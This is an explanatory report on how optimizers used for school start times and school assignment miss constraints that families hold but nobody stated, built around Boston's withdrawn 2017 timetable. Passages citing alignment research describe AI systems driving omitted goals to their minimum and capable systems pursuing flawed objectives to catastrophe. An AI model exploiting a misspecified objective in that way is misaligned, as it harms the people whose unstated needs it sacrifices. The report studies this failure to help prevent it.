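# Finding unstated stakeholder constraints before deploying optimizers in public services

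## How an optimizer comes to ignore something people care about

School districts, transit agencies and other public bodies use optimization software for plans with too many interacting parts to work out by hand. A school district has to decide when each school starts, which bus serves each stop and which school each child is assigned to. A bus that finishes early at one school can then serve another, so changing one school's start time changes the cost of busing for others. The software, called an optimizer, searches the possible plans for the one that scores best on a stated objective within stated constraints.

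Families and staff build arrangements around the school timetable, such as a parent's shift pattern or an older child walking a younger one home. Few of these arrangements appear in any district database, so a plan can satisfy every rule in the model, beat every other plan on the objective, and still fail on the first morning because it disrupts them. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026), a study of optimization software that works through dialogue, observes that in practice solving a model is often easier than finding the right model to solve.

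### Objectives, constraints and penalties

An optimization model begins with the choices open to the planner, such as the start time of each school. The objective is the quantity that the optimizer maximizes or minimizes, such as the number of buses. It is often a weighted sum of several goals, with weights that express how much of one goal the district would give up for another.

A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, such as "No high school starts before 8:00." The optimizer discards any plan that breaks it, however cheap. A penalty is an amount added to the objective when a plan does something undesirable but allowed, such as "Add the cost of one bus for every high school that starts before 8:00." Under this penalty, the optimizer will start a high school at 7:30 whenever that saves more than one bus.

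An unstated constraint is a condition that the people affected by a plan need or expect it to meet, but that the model omits or includes without effect. The optimizer's output gives no sign of it, because a report that the plan is feasible and optimal applies only to the model.

Drossman and colleagues use a small model of San Francisco schools that has all of these parts. Ten schools must each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The only hard constraint is that each school gets exactly one time, which leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible plans. A person judging those plans would want the smallest value of

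α × (largest number of students starting at any one time) + β × (average change from current start times) − (the value that person places on each school's new time).

The first term stands in for the size of the bus fleet, and α and β are weights. The third term covers everything specific to a school or family, such as an after-school club or a morning routine. In one version of the software, the model starts with only the first two terms. When somebody mentions a school's needs, the software adds a constraint that fixes or forbids a time for that school. Until then, the optimizer treats all three times as equally good for the school, apart from their effect on crowding and change.

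### Three schools and a tie

Many districts space their start times into three tiers, such as 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, so that one bus can serve up to three schools in a morning, as Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) explain in *From School Buses to Start Times*. In a small example, a district has three schools, A, B and C, which start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. Each school needs ten buses, and a bus can get from any school to any other between bells, so the same ten buses can serve all three in any order. The district decides that A, a high school, must no longer start at 7:30. If each slot still has one school, four plans remain. The last column shows how much each plan changes start times in school-hours, where one school-hour is one school moving by one hour.

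| Plan | A | B | C | Buses | School-hours moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 8:30 | 7:30 | 9:30 | 10 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| 2 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 7:30 | 10 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| 3 | 9:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 | 10 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| 4 | 9:30 | 8:30 | 7:30 | 10 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |

An optimizer that counts only buses rates all four plans equally. Which one it returns depends on accidents such as the software's search order. If all four are equally likely, the district has a three-in-four chance of getting a plan that moves schools twice as far as necessary, with no saving.

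A change penalty, which grows with how far a plan departs from current arrangements, breaks the tie. Suppose the objective is the number of buses plus w for each school-hour moved. Plan 1 then scores 10 + 2w and the others 10 + 4w, so any w above zero selects plan 1. The size of w matters only when the plans need different numbers of buses. If plan 4 needed only nine buses, it would score 9 + 4w and would win whenever w is below one half, meaning that the district thinks saving one bus matters more than avoiding two extra school-hours of disruption.

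The form of the penalty also matters. A penalty that counts only the number of schools moved gives plans 1 and 4 the same score, since each moves two schools, even though plan 4 moves each by two hours. A change penalty also doesn't account for what a particular change would disrupt. If half of B's teachers leave their own children at a nursery that opens at 7:30, plan 1 is a bad choice. Plans 2 and 4 would avoid this problem, but the penalty ranks them lower.

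Ties of this kind occur in working software. *Dynamic Discretization Discovery for the Multi-Depot Vehicle Scheduling Problem with Trip Shifting* (2023) describes a method that may shift the departure times of trips to save on vehicles. Because the method doesn't penalize shifts, its solution may alter the timetable unnecessarily. A second pass corrects this by holding the cost fixed and minimizing the total minutes of deviation from the original timetable. This doesn't worsen the result on the stated objective, so it is hard to see a good reason to leave it out. Bertsimas and colleagues note that a district using a school start-time model can also limit change by penalizing any time other than a school's current one.

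### When an omitted goal competes with a stated one

In the three-school district, change was unrelated to bus cost, so the harm was a matter of luck. The problem is worse when meeting the omitted goal takes resources that could serve the stated one. Suppose a district asks only for the fewest buses. Short rides require more buses, because a bus that must reach school quickly can make fewer stops on the way. The optimizer will therefore lengthen rides whenever that saves a bus, up to any maximum ride time in the model. Bertsimas and colleagues avoid this by giving their routing model both a maximum ride time and a term in the objective for the total time students spend on the bus.

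*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first presented in 2020) formalizes this argument. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, all of which a person values and wants more of. Raising any attribute uses up some of a shared limit, so the person cannot have everything. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a machine an objective that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L), and the machine keeps increasing that objective for as long as it can.

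Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the shared limit to raise an attribute in the objective. The objective would then rise, so the process had not settled.

How much harm this does depends on the floor of each omitted attribute, the lowest value it can take. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that an outcome at the floor may not even be bad. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, there are two. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. Second, the floor of some omitted attribute must be low enough for the situation to become very bad before the attribute reaches it. Diminishing returns, where each further unit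 of the shared limit used on an attribute adds less to the person's welfare than the one before, are nearly sufficient for the first condition.

In a small, mild example of this effect, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a system that recommends content to users. The true measure of its success is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. If none can fall below zero, the best outcome sets each at 5, for a total of 20. An optimizer told to maximize only revenue and engagement sets those two at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the true total rises at first, then levels off and falls, so early results would have looked encouraging.

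The theorem applies only when every attribute competes for the same limited resource, so it gives no prediction for the three-school tie, where there is no competition. It also assumes that any attribute can fall without lowering others. If an omitted goal rises and falls with a stated one, pursuing the stated goal protects the omitted one too. A hard constraint also changes the result, because it limits how bad an attribute can get. A 60-minute limit on rides stops them from reaching 90 minutes, though it does not make them short.

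Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that there are two further ways to avoid this problem. The first is for the machine to hold all omitted attributes at their starting values, so that every gain on its objective is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to do when the omitted attributes are many and unknown. The second is for the machine to proceed in small steps, with the person revising the objective between steps so that it always covers what matters most at that point. This guarantees improvement provided the machine never sacrifices anything without gaining something in return and does not change the world faster than people can react.

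A district's situation differs from the model. Start times come in discrete slots, and a district adopts one plan at a time, whereas the machine in the theorem optimizes without end. Reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS also questioned how far the results of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* apply to current real-world settings, according to the 2020 meta-review. The theorem is probably best read as showing the direction in which optimization pushes, not as a forecast of how much harm a given plan will do.

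### Four kinds of omission

Careless drafting explains only some of the gaps in a model. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares objectives with contracts, which economists expect to be incomplete. Writing down every contingency is costly or impossible, and the parties deliberately leave some matters open because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Courts cannot enforce some contract terms, just as engineers cannot implement some objectives.

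That last reason seems to matter little in school scheduling. Bertsimas and colleagues found that they could represent every objective and constraint that districts were interested in with two kinds of cost, one for a school at a given time and one for a pair of schools at a given pair of times. Their list includes after-school programmes, partnerships between schools and equity between neighbourhoods. So when such a condition is missing, the mathematics is rarely the cause, and it is more useful to ask where information about it stopped being passed on. This can happen in four places, each shown here with an invented example.

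- The designers do not know of the condition. One crossing guard covers two schools on the same road, one after the other, and nobody in the transport office has heard of the arrangement.
- The people who hold the condition find it too obvious to mention. Parents who fill in a survey on start times do not add that a six-year-old should not wait at a roadside stop in the dark.
- Somebody stated the condition and nobody encoded it. A principal tells a public meeting that two schools share a gym and cannot both finish at 2:30, and the remark goes into the minutes and no further.
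- The model contains the condition, but the condition has no effect. The objective includes a change penalty with so small a weight that saving one bus outweighs moving thirty schools.

The distinction matters when checking whether a search was adequate, because a method that finds one kind of omission can completely miss another. A longer survey may reach the crossing guard, but it will do little to reveal the six-year-old's problem, because the parents already had a chance to mention the dark and saw no need to. They would object at once if they saw a draft plan with a 6:40 pickup. Finding the shared gym omission requires no new consultation, only someone to go through the minutes and check whether each request is in the model.

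A condition that is in the model but has no effect is the easiest to overlook, because a reviewer will see it there and assume it is covered. Its weight may be too small, or another rule may cancel it, as happened with the priority that Boston's school assignment gave to children living within walking distance. One test is to delete the condition and run the optimizer again. If the plan stays the same, someone has to check whether the plan meets the condition anyway or the model is failing to enforce it.

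### Why small changes break less

A planner working by hand usually starts from last year's timetable and changes a few entries. That timetable contains a lot of information that nobody wrote down, because where it once disrupted something important, people either complained until the district fixed it or rearranged their lives around it. So leaving a school's time alone preserves whatever now depends on it, including things the planner has never heard of.

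Suppose a district has 100 schools, and changing any one school's start time has a one-in-ten chance of breaking an unstated constraint, independently of the others. A planner who changes five start times would break 0.5 constraints on average and has a 59% chance of breaking none. A system that changes 85 would break 8.5 on average and has about a one-in-8,000 chance of breaking none. Eighty-five is a realistic number because the plan Boston proposed in 2017 would have changed start times at 85% of its schools, by a median of one hour, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. Conditions that link two schools, such as siblings or shared staff, widen the gap further, because changing five start times affects about 10% of all pairs of schools and changing 85 affects 98%.

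Small changes also leave time to learn. When five schools move and one objects, the planner can find out why, fix the problem and remember the reason next year. This is much the same as the small-steps condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. After a complete redesign, the objections arrive together, and reversing one school's move may disrupt the bus schedule for a dozen others.

An optimizer without a change penalty does not favor the existing plan, even when almost nothing in its input has changed. *Optimization and Persistence* (Brown, Dell and Wood, 1997) describes a United States Coast Guard district that used an optimizer to schedule 16 cutters (patrol ships) over 13 weeks with the least time in transit. In the summer of 1994, after the district had published its schedule, one cutter's three-week absence was postponed by three weeks. With that single change to its input, the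 software proposed 52 major changes affecting 11 of the 16 cutters. Each major change added a week's patrol to a ship's schedule or removed one. The team then limited transit time to the 570 hours of the published schedule and had the optimizer minimize changes to that schedule instead. The new run made 11 major changes, five of them to the schedule of the cutter whose absence had been postponed. This is a single case reported by the people who built the software, but they add that in their experience this kind of upheaval is among the most common complaints about optimization.

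Limiting changes to a timetable can make it worse on the measures being optimized. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Curriculum-Based Course Timetabling with Continuity Across Semesters* (Meier, Stidsen and colleagues, 2026) examines a campus of the Technical University of Munich, where research collaborations and other commitments depend on courses keeping their time from one year to the next. The study set a hard limit on how many course sessions could move from the previous year's slot. Loosening the limit significantly improved the timetable for both lecturers and students, though with diminishing returns beyond a certain point. Those gains include only what the model measures, so the score does not fall if a collaboration lapses because a lecture moved to Thursday.

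*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies highly capable AI systems that pursue a fixed objective which scores outcomes and misses part of what the designer wants. Under the paper's conditions, such a system produces catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe and limiting the system's capability by the right amount gives good results. The paper also notes that most known cases of software exploiting a flawed objective have been benign. Only part of this applies to a school district, where randomly shuffled start times would do a great deal of damage because the district would put them into force. Protection comes from staying close to arrangements that people already live with, which a weak or aimless search does not ensure.

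Staying close to the current schedule also doesn't protect everyone equally. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that when districts change start times piecemeal, the most vocal and best-connected schools may benefit the most. A change penalty has a similar bias because it penalizes moving a school out of a bad slot as much as moving one out of a good slot.

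## Boston's 2017 school start times

On 7 December 2017 Boston's school district published new start times for most of its 125 schools, and 15 days later it withdrew them. The district had consulted people for 18 months, and Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had built the model behind the timetable. Boston is a good case for diagnosis because the three later published a technical appendix listing the terms they had explored, so a reader can compare families' objections with what the model could represent.

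Most of the old start times dated from 1990, when the district sorted its schools into three tiers. The tiers were supposed to rotate every five years, but Bertsimas and colleagues report that the district never enforced this. Nearly half the schools had also recently lengthened their day by 40 minutes, so a third of elementary students did not get out until 4:10 p.m., according to the news explainer *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered*. Changing one school at a time was risky because even a single change could be expensive. In 2016, a new start time at one school unexpectedly added more than $1 million to costs, according to *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

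### What the district asked and what it heard

In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, published in The Regulatory Review, Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman puts the consultation at about 10,000 people and 17 meetings. Boston Public Schools gave a breakdown in *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), its 15 November slides for the School Committee, which governs the district. The slides list survey answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff, 1,660 comments through a web form, more than 300 community members at 17 events and more than 100 students. That comes to roughly 10,500, of which four in five were survey answers, so most participants took part only by filling in a questionnaire.

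The questionnaire listed eleven start times, from 7:00 to 9:30 in 15-minute steps. Parents and staff rated each from 1 ("strongly dislike") to 7 ("strongly like"). Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but there was little agreement. At one large elementary school, where 76 parents answered, every time on the list had at least one parent who liked it and at least one who disliked it.

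The district saw little point in optimizing the average rating, since any time would have supporters and critics at every school. It turned to four broader goals that people seemed to agree on: start more high school students after 8:00, dismiss fewer elementary students after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special education students, and put money saved on buses into classrooms. The district wanted to achieve all four equitably.

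These goals match most of the themes in the district's slides, but they omit families' request for more care before and after school at schools with early or late hours. The slides also quote people who depended on the existing timetable. One parent wanted the school day to end late "so I can work until 5", and a teacher at a late-starting school, who relied on starting after their own children, wrote "please don't change us!" The School Committee had these remarks three weeks before it voted.

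### How the model chose a timetable

Bertsimas and colleagues could find a timetable's exact bus cost only by routing every bus in the city, and there were far too many possible timetables to do this for each. They therefore estimated the cost from pairs of schools, which took less computation.

Their routing software first produced several alternative sets of bus trips for each school. For any two trips, let Δ be the time between the end of the first and the beginning of the second, and let T be the longest gap the team was willing to count as a good match. The cost of the pair is

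−(1 − Δ/T) if one bus can serve both trips and Δ is less than T, and 0 otherwise.

Since the optimizer looks for the lowest total, a negative cost is a reward. The cost is −1 when a bus can go straight from one trip to the next. If T is 30 minutes, a 12-minute gap has a cost of −0.6. The sum of these costs over all the trips of two schools is the cost for that pair of schools at that pair of start times. Used alone, these costs left too few schools at the early and late ends of the morning, which raised the number of buses. The team therefore added a second reward that grows with the gap between two schools' start times.

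The optimizer treats the other goals as penalties on schools or pairs of schools and minimizes their weighted sum, with weights that the district chooses. For example, a high school that starts before 8:00 adds to one of these penalties. For special education, the team used the survey ratings at schools with many special education students, weighted by the number of those students. This seems to be the main way individual ratings could influence the final plan.

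Solving the whole problem at once is impractical, so the team used local search. The software starts from a random timetable, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while the others stay fixed, and repeats until nothing improves. It then starts again from another random timetable and keeps the best result. In tests on made-up districts, restarts helped more than changing larger groups of schools together. Because the starting timetables are random, the search itself isn't biased toward the current one.

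The model did include at least one condition unrelated to buses or sleep. The team prevented large neighbouring high schools from dismissing at the same time because this could have been unsafe at nearby public transport stops. Such a condition is easy to identify and model because school staff can notice the problem, it concerns two named schools, and it translates directly into a penalty for assigning a pair of schools a particular pair of times.

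### The plan and the protest

On 6 December, the School Committee unanimously approved a policy that set out the criteria start times should meet. Officials planned to release individual schools' hours the next day, according to The Boston Globe's *Boston School Committee approves new start times* (2017). In *Many Boston high-school students will get to sleep in a bit later*, the local blogger adamg (2017) relayed a radio report that the MIT team was due to work through the night to get them ready. Families therefore learned their own school's time only after the vote.

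The plan performed much better than the old timetable on the measures the district had chosen. Only 6% of high school students would have started before 8:00, down from 74%, and only 15% of elementary students would have finished after 4:00, down from 33%. The Regulatory Review reports that about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00 a.m., whereas white students had been the most likely to get those times under the old timetable.

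The team's papers give different figures for the savings. Bertsimas and colleagues estimate that up to $18 million could have gone into classrooms. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, which the team wrote with district staff, puts the additional saving at $12 million a year. The figures may differ partly because the first is an upper limit and the second excludes what the district had already saved through better bus routes. Neither figure includes costs to families.

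WBUR (2017) reported that the plan changed start times at 105 of the 125 schools and that some elementary schools would start as early as 7:15 a.m. The office of Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council, found that start times at 17 elementary schools would shift by two hours or more.

The Mendell and the Manning, both in the Jamaica Plain neighbourhood, were two of the schools set to move from a 9:30 start to 7:15. Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* quotes a mother of three at the Manning whose family had chosen the school partly because it started late. The children's father worked nights, and the morning was when he saw them.

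A school that starts at 7:15 ends at 1:15 if its day lasts six hours, or at 1:55 if it lasts 6 hours and 40 minutes, as a 9:30 to 4:10 schedule does. Civil rights groups, including the Boston branch of the NAACP, cited both dismissal times in a letter published on 14 December and quoted in *Read the letter from the NAACP condemning the new Boston Public School* (2017). They argued that parents of color were more likely to hold low-wage jobs with little flexibility, and that many could not pay for the extra care. At the Manning, after-school care already cost $325 a month per child, and the plan would have added two and a quarter hours to each afternoon.

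Families with children of different ages faced up to three bus schedules and a morning departure that stretched over 90 minutes, according to The Regulatory Review. Later hours for high schools, the most popular part of the plan, also caused problems because some teenagers had jobs after school or collected younger siblings. Citizens for Public Schools (2018), an advocacy group, told the School Committee that a youth programme had polled about three dozen Boston students and that all of them opposed the change. A poll that small, run by one programme, cannot measure opinion across a city, but it is enough to reveal a problem.

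About 200 opponents came to a School Committee meeting on 13 December, and more than 8,000 people signed a petition. On 15 December Superintendent Tommy Chang said the district would reconsider the times. He withdrew them on 22 December, after another week of meetings. The letter to families, printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, admitted to "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The policy itself stayed in force, as did the new bus routes, which the district had introduced separately.

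### Checking the objections against the model

The technical appendix lists kinds of goals the team explored with the district. It doesn't give the weights behind the December timetable, so it can show that a term was available but not whether it affected the timetable. The table pairs each objection with the closest term in the appendix and shows where the information was most likely lost.

| Objection | Closest term in the appendix | Likely kind of omission |
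|---|---|---|
| The school moves too far from its current time | A penalty for any time other than the current one | Known, then left out or given too little weight |
| Elementary school ends at 1:15 or 1:55 | A penalty for ending late, none for ending early | Too obvious for anyone to mention |
| Siblings have separate schedules | None for households; one for partner schools | Too obvious to mention, or never collected |
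| Families need more after-school care | A limit on how late a school may end, to leave time for activities | Stated, but not encoded |
| Parents cannot change their working hours | Only the survey ratings | Stated, but not encoded |
| High school students have jobs or look after siblings | The same limit on how late a school may end | Probably unknown to the designers |
| The burden falls hardest on low-income families | A measure of equality between groups | Present, but measuring something else |

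Change from the current start time is the most telling entry. A penalty for change is the first item on the appendix's list, and Bertsimas and colleagues let the district choose how it depends on the size of the change, so the team already had a way to account for disruption. But limiting change was not one of the four goals. The caption to the team's published comparison of scenarios mentions early high school starts, late elementary dismissals, survey score and the spread of start times, but not how far start times would move. An official comparing two scenarios on those measures would have had no reason to prefer the less disruptive one.

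The December run either left out the change penalty or gave it too little weight to affect the result. Trying to delete the penalty and rerun the model would have revealed either problem overnight.

District officials knew the moves would be large. The Regulatory Review quotes them as reporting that most schools had to change and that some had to shift "by two hours or more". They presented this as necessary to meet the health and equity goals, but those two goals may not have required all of this change. A high school that starts at 7:30 needs to move by little more than half an hour to start after 8:00. An elementary school that ends at 4:10 meets the dismissal goal if it moves ten minutes earlier. For such a school, start times of 7:15, 8:15 and 9:20 score the same on the dismissal goal, so the other terms, chiefly bus costs, determine the choice. Once the high schools had left the earliest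 slot, buses would have stood idle then unless elementary schools took their place.

Wu's proposal that no school should move by more than an hour in a year would work as a hard constraint. Since the median change was one hour, it would have ruled out at most half of the plan's changes, and it would not by itself have prevented a 7:30 high school or a 9:30 elementary school from meeting its goal. But it would probably have required more buses and might have preserved some of the old inequality. Goodman expects that trade-off, and argues that a rerun that favoured stability, especially for families with children at different schools, might have won more support but been somewhat less equitable. Reruns with different limits could have measured the loss of equity before the vote.

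The schedule included very early dismissals because the model penalized only late endings. Parents had complained about elementary schools that ended after 4:00, which led to the penalty. Nobody had complained about a 1:15 dismissal, presumably because nobody had suggested one, so 1:15 scored as well as 3:00 on the dismissal goal. Joi Ito of MIT, who met the team a month or so after the withdrawal, notes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the team could have added constraints against such extremes. A reviewer can look for this problem without consulting anyone by asking, for each one-sided goal, what the worst value in the other direction would be.

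The model does not represent households, so it has no direct way to account for siblings. Martin told Education Week (2019) that start times are also about "the life of parents", but the model could include parents' needs only as properties of single schools or pairs of schools. A pairwise term could still have covered siblings. If n families have children at both of two schools, the model could add n times some penalty whenever the two start times are awkwardly far apart or too close for one parent to reach both. The appendix has a similar term for schools that share activities and need compatible hours. The value of n would come from enrolment and address records. The questionnaire would have been little help, since people rated each start time separately and could not indicate that two schools' times had to fit together.

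Parents raised after-school care during the consultation, and the district listed it on a slide as one of its main themes, but no term in the appendix covers it. The closest term is for a school that must end early enough for an activity, which would push dismissals earlier and make the shortage of care worse. The designers probably never heard about high school students' jobs. The survey went to parents and staff, and the three students on the district's working group came from two schools. The district had met more than 100 students, so Citizens for Public Schools overstates the problem when it writes that students "were not asked", but neither the district's goals nor its list of themes mentions student work.

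The disagreement over equity was about what to measure. The appendix describes a penalty on the squared difference between two groups' average costs, where each start time at a school has a cost. If each start time has the same cost for everyone, the penalty is zero when both groups have the same share of each start time. The district's equity check also looked at how start times were distributed, and found no racial or economic pattern in the changes. The NAACP and its partner objected in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times* that an equity assessment has to go beyond an equal distribution of times. A 1:15 dismissal is much harder on a family in which both parents work fixed shifts than on a family with a parent at home. The formula could have accounted for this if the district had supplied costs that differed with family circumstances.

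Not everyone would call the failure an omission. Goodman also thinks the change may have been unacceptable to too many families however the district explained it. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, a later paper on San Francisco's start times, attributes past failures to policy issues that arose despite state-of-the-art optimization. Some opponents were certainly defending good start times, and whether they should have prevailed is a separate question. But a purely political explanation leaves out groups that supported later high school start times and stood to gain from a fairer distribution, yet still objected to specific effects on work, care and siblings. The district could have found those effects beforehand.

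### Why ratings of start times miss the cost of moving

Suppose a family's school now starts at time s and the district moves it to time t. Let v(t) be how much the family would like starting at t once it had fully settled into the new routine. Let k(s, t) be the cost of getting there, such as finding new childcare, changing a shift or giving up a carpool. The family's total loss is

v(s) − v(t) + k(s, t).

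At best, the Boston survey measured v. Two families at a 9:30 school might both rate 9:30 and 7:15 as a 4. Judging by the survey, neither would mind moving to 7:15. But if one has a grandparent at home all day and the other has arranged two jobs around the current hours, the move is easy for the first and may be ruinous for the second. A larger sample would not help, because the survey answers don't include k.

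Some respondents probably thought of their current arrangements when they rated each time, which would mix part of k into v. The wording, "How do you feel about the following start times", leaves open whether to consider those arrangements, whether the change would come next month or in two years, and whether a sibling's school would move too. An analyst cannot separate the effects of these different assumptions afterwards.

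Bertsimas and colleagues lost more information when they rescaled each person's ratings so that the favourite time scored 1 and the least favourite 0. They did this because some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, but it also removed differences in how strongly people felt. Ratings that run only from 4 to 5 end up with the same range as ratings that run from 1 to 7, so a 7:15 start could score 0 both for a parent who finds it slightly annoying and for one who would have to leave a job.

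This helps to explain how the district could expect complaints and still misjudge them. Ratings differed so much within each school that no start time could please everyone, and officials inferred that any plan would leave some people unhappy at every school. That was correct for the ratings, v, but the burden of changing times, k, is zero for every family at a school that keeps its time, so the current timetable suits everybody in this respect. Ito writes that the team knew some families would be unhappy but was unprepared for the scale of the response.

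Parents at the Mendell seem to have run into the same gap between general and specific questions. One father said that longtime parents remembered only being asked something like whether they would favour an earlier start, to which people at a 9:30 school would naturally answer yes. The district's slides show that the survey did list specific times, so these recollections may be incomplete. But families could not have learned from either version of the question that their own school might move to 7:15. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) adds that few parents understood that later high schools would mean earlier elementary schools, so those who supported later high school starts in a survey had not necessarily accepted that trade-off.

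Survey response rates were also lower at schools with a larger share of disadvantaged students, whose families had the least room to adjust. To stabilize the scores of schools with few answers, the team added three imaginary parents to every school, each holding the average opinion of all parents who had responded across the district. These three made up 4% of the parents' score at a school with 76 real responses, but half at a school with three. The score therefore depended most on the opinions of parents elsewhere at the schools where disadvantaged families answered least.

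Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that, partly because of these low response rates, the survey could not show whether families with different incomes want different school hours for their younger children because of parents' work schedules. The civil rights groups raised that point in their letter a week after the timetable came out.

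## School assignment in Boston and San Francisco

Boston's start-time survey collected families' opinions on a timetable that might never be adopted. In districts that let families choose among public schools, families rank schools on an application that helps decide where their own child goes. These ranked lists therefore give much more careful evidence of what families want than a questionnaire can. Some constraints still went unstated. In Boston, a condition that nearly everyone believed to be in force had almost no effect. In San Francisco, much of what kept families from schools they might otherwise have chosen did not appear in the lists.

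### How ranked lists become places

An assignment mechanism is a fixed procedure that assigns applicants to schools using their ranked lists, the number of seats at each school, priorities for some applicants (siblings of current pupils, for example), and lottery numbers that order applicants with equal priority. Unlike the start-time optimizer, it doesn't score whole plans, but its inputs are just as limited. A family that cannot get to a school across town can guard against being assigned there only by ranking that school low or leaving it off the list.

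Boston adopted a mechanism called deferred acceptance in 2005, and San Francisco did so in 2019. *Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) sets out the version described below.

1. Each child applies to the first school on their list. A school with more applicants than seats sorts them by priority and then by lottery number, holds as many as it has seats for, and rejects the others.
2. Each rejected child applies to the next school on their list. The school compares the new applicants with the children it is already holding, keeps those with the strongest claims and rejects the rest, who may include a child it held a moment earlier.
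3. The second step repeats until no school rejects anyone. Only then do the held places become final.

A computer does all of this from lists that families submit once. A child whose list runs out stays unassigned, and the district finds them a place some other way.

Suppose Elm, Oak and Ash are schools with one seat each. Ana and Ben both rank them Elm, Oak, Ash, and Cal ranks them Oak, Elm, Ash. Elm gives priority to Ben, then Ana, then Cal. Oak gives priority to Ana because she lives next door, then Cal, then Ben. In the first step, Elm holds Ben and rejects Ana, while Oak holds Cal. Ana then applies to Oak, which holds her and rejects Cal. Cal applies to Elm, loses to Ben, and goes to Ash. The final assignment is Ben at Elm, Ana at Oak and Cal at Ash.

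### Why Boston changed its mechanism in 2005

Boston's earlier mechanism made assignments final in every round. It gave places at a school first to the families that had ranked it highest, and used priorities only to choose between families that had ranked it equally high, as Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2013) explain in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston*.

With the same three lists, Elm would have permanently admitted Ben, and Oak would have permanently admitted Cal. By the time Ana applied to Oak, Cal would have had its only seat despite having a weaker claim, and Ana would have ended up at Ash. Her parents could have avoided this by pretending that Oak was their first choice. The mechanism therefore rewarded families who knew how to misreport their preferences, at the expense of those who answered honestly.

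It also made the lists unreliable as evidence of what families wanted. A district that counted first choices to decide which schools to expand would have counted Ana's family as preferring Oak, when they preferred Elm. Any planner who uses past applications to find out what people need must first check whether the rules gave applicants a reason to misstate their preferences.

In December 2003, a community engagement process in Boston considered six proposals for redrawing the city's school zones. The School Committee adopted none of them, and the only recommendation it accepted was replacing the assignment algorithm.

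Under deferred acceptance, no family can get a better place by misstating its preferences, a property economists call strategy-proofness. Listing Elm first doesn't hurt Ana's chance at Oak, because Oak doesn't permanently assign its seat while she is being turned down elsewhere. Boston could therefore print simple advice on its application form: "List your school choice in your true order of preference." The advice is sound only because families may list as many schools as they like. If the form had room for only three, a family would have to consider whether to list a school it would probably not get.

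### A neighbourhood priority with almost no effect

In 1999, Boston stopped using race and ethnicity to place pupils, and many people then called for a return to neighbourhood schools. The School Committee kept school choice but offered a compromise. Children from a school's walk zone, the area within walking distance, would have priority for half its seats, and the other half would be open to everyone. The superintendent at the time hoped this would satisfy both camps.

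A child from the walk zone qualifies for both reserved and open seats, so the software must fill one kind first. The policy didn't specify which, and Boston's software filled the reserved seats first.

For example, suppose a school has 10 seats, 5 of them reserved, and 20 applicants whose lottery order alternates between nearby and distant, starting with nearby. With no priority, the first 10 in the lottery get in, and 5 of them live nearby.

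If the school fills the reserved seats first, they go to the nearby children in lottery positions 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The five open seats then go to the best remaining numbers, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, all held by distant children. The school admits the same ten pupils, five of them nearby, as it would with no priority.

If the open seats are filled first, they go to the children in positions 1 to 5, three of whom live nearby. The reserved seats then go to the next five nearby children, in positions 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15. Eight of the ten pupils now live nearby, although the lottery and the size of the reserve are unchanged.

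Dur and colleagues found the same effect in Boston's records for 2009 to 2012. They reran the assignment once without any walk-zone priority and once with the priority on every seat. Among 8,333 applicants for K1, the kindergarten year for four-year-olds, removing the priority changed the placement of only 3%, while extending it to every seat changed 19%. Boston's compromise of applying the priority to half the seats therefore produced nearly the same placements as having no priority.

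| Rule for K1 seats | Share of applicants placed at a walk-zone school |
|---|---|
| No walk-zone priority | 46.2% |
| Half reserved, reserved seats first | 46.6% |
| Half reserved, Boston's actual rules | 47.2% |
| Half reserved, open seats first | 54.8% |
| Walk-zone priority at every seat | 57.4% |

The percentages are low because about a quarter of applicants got no place in this round under any of the rules. Boston's rules differed slightly from a pure reserved-first order because siblings from outside the walk zone tried for open seats first. Switching from reserved-first to open-first would have moved 691 more children into walk-zone schools over the four years, about three-quarters of the difference between no walk-zone priority and walk-zone priority at every seat. Boston's policy had the same effect as filling open seats first with only 5% to 10% of seats reserved.

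This result has two causes, and the ten-seat school shows both. Once the reserved seats are full, 15 applicants remain and only five live nearby, so nearby children are outnumbered two to one. Those five also have the worst lottery numbers of the nearby group, because the children with better numbers already have places. A fresh lottery for the open seats would fix only the second problem. On average, nearby children would then win a third of the five open seats, for a total of about 6.7 seats instead of 8. In Boston's data, using a separate lottery for each half of the seats raised the K1 share only to 48.4%.

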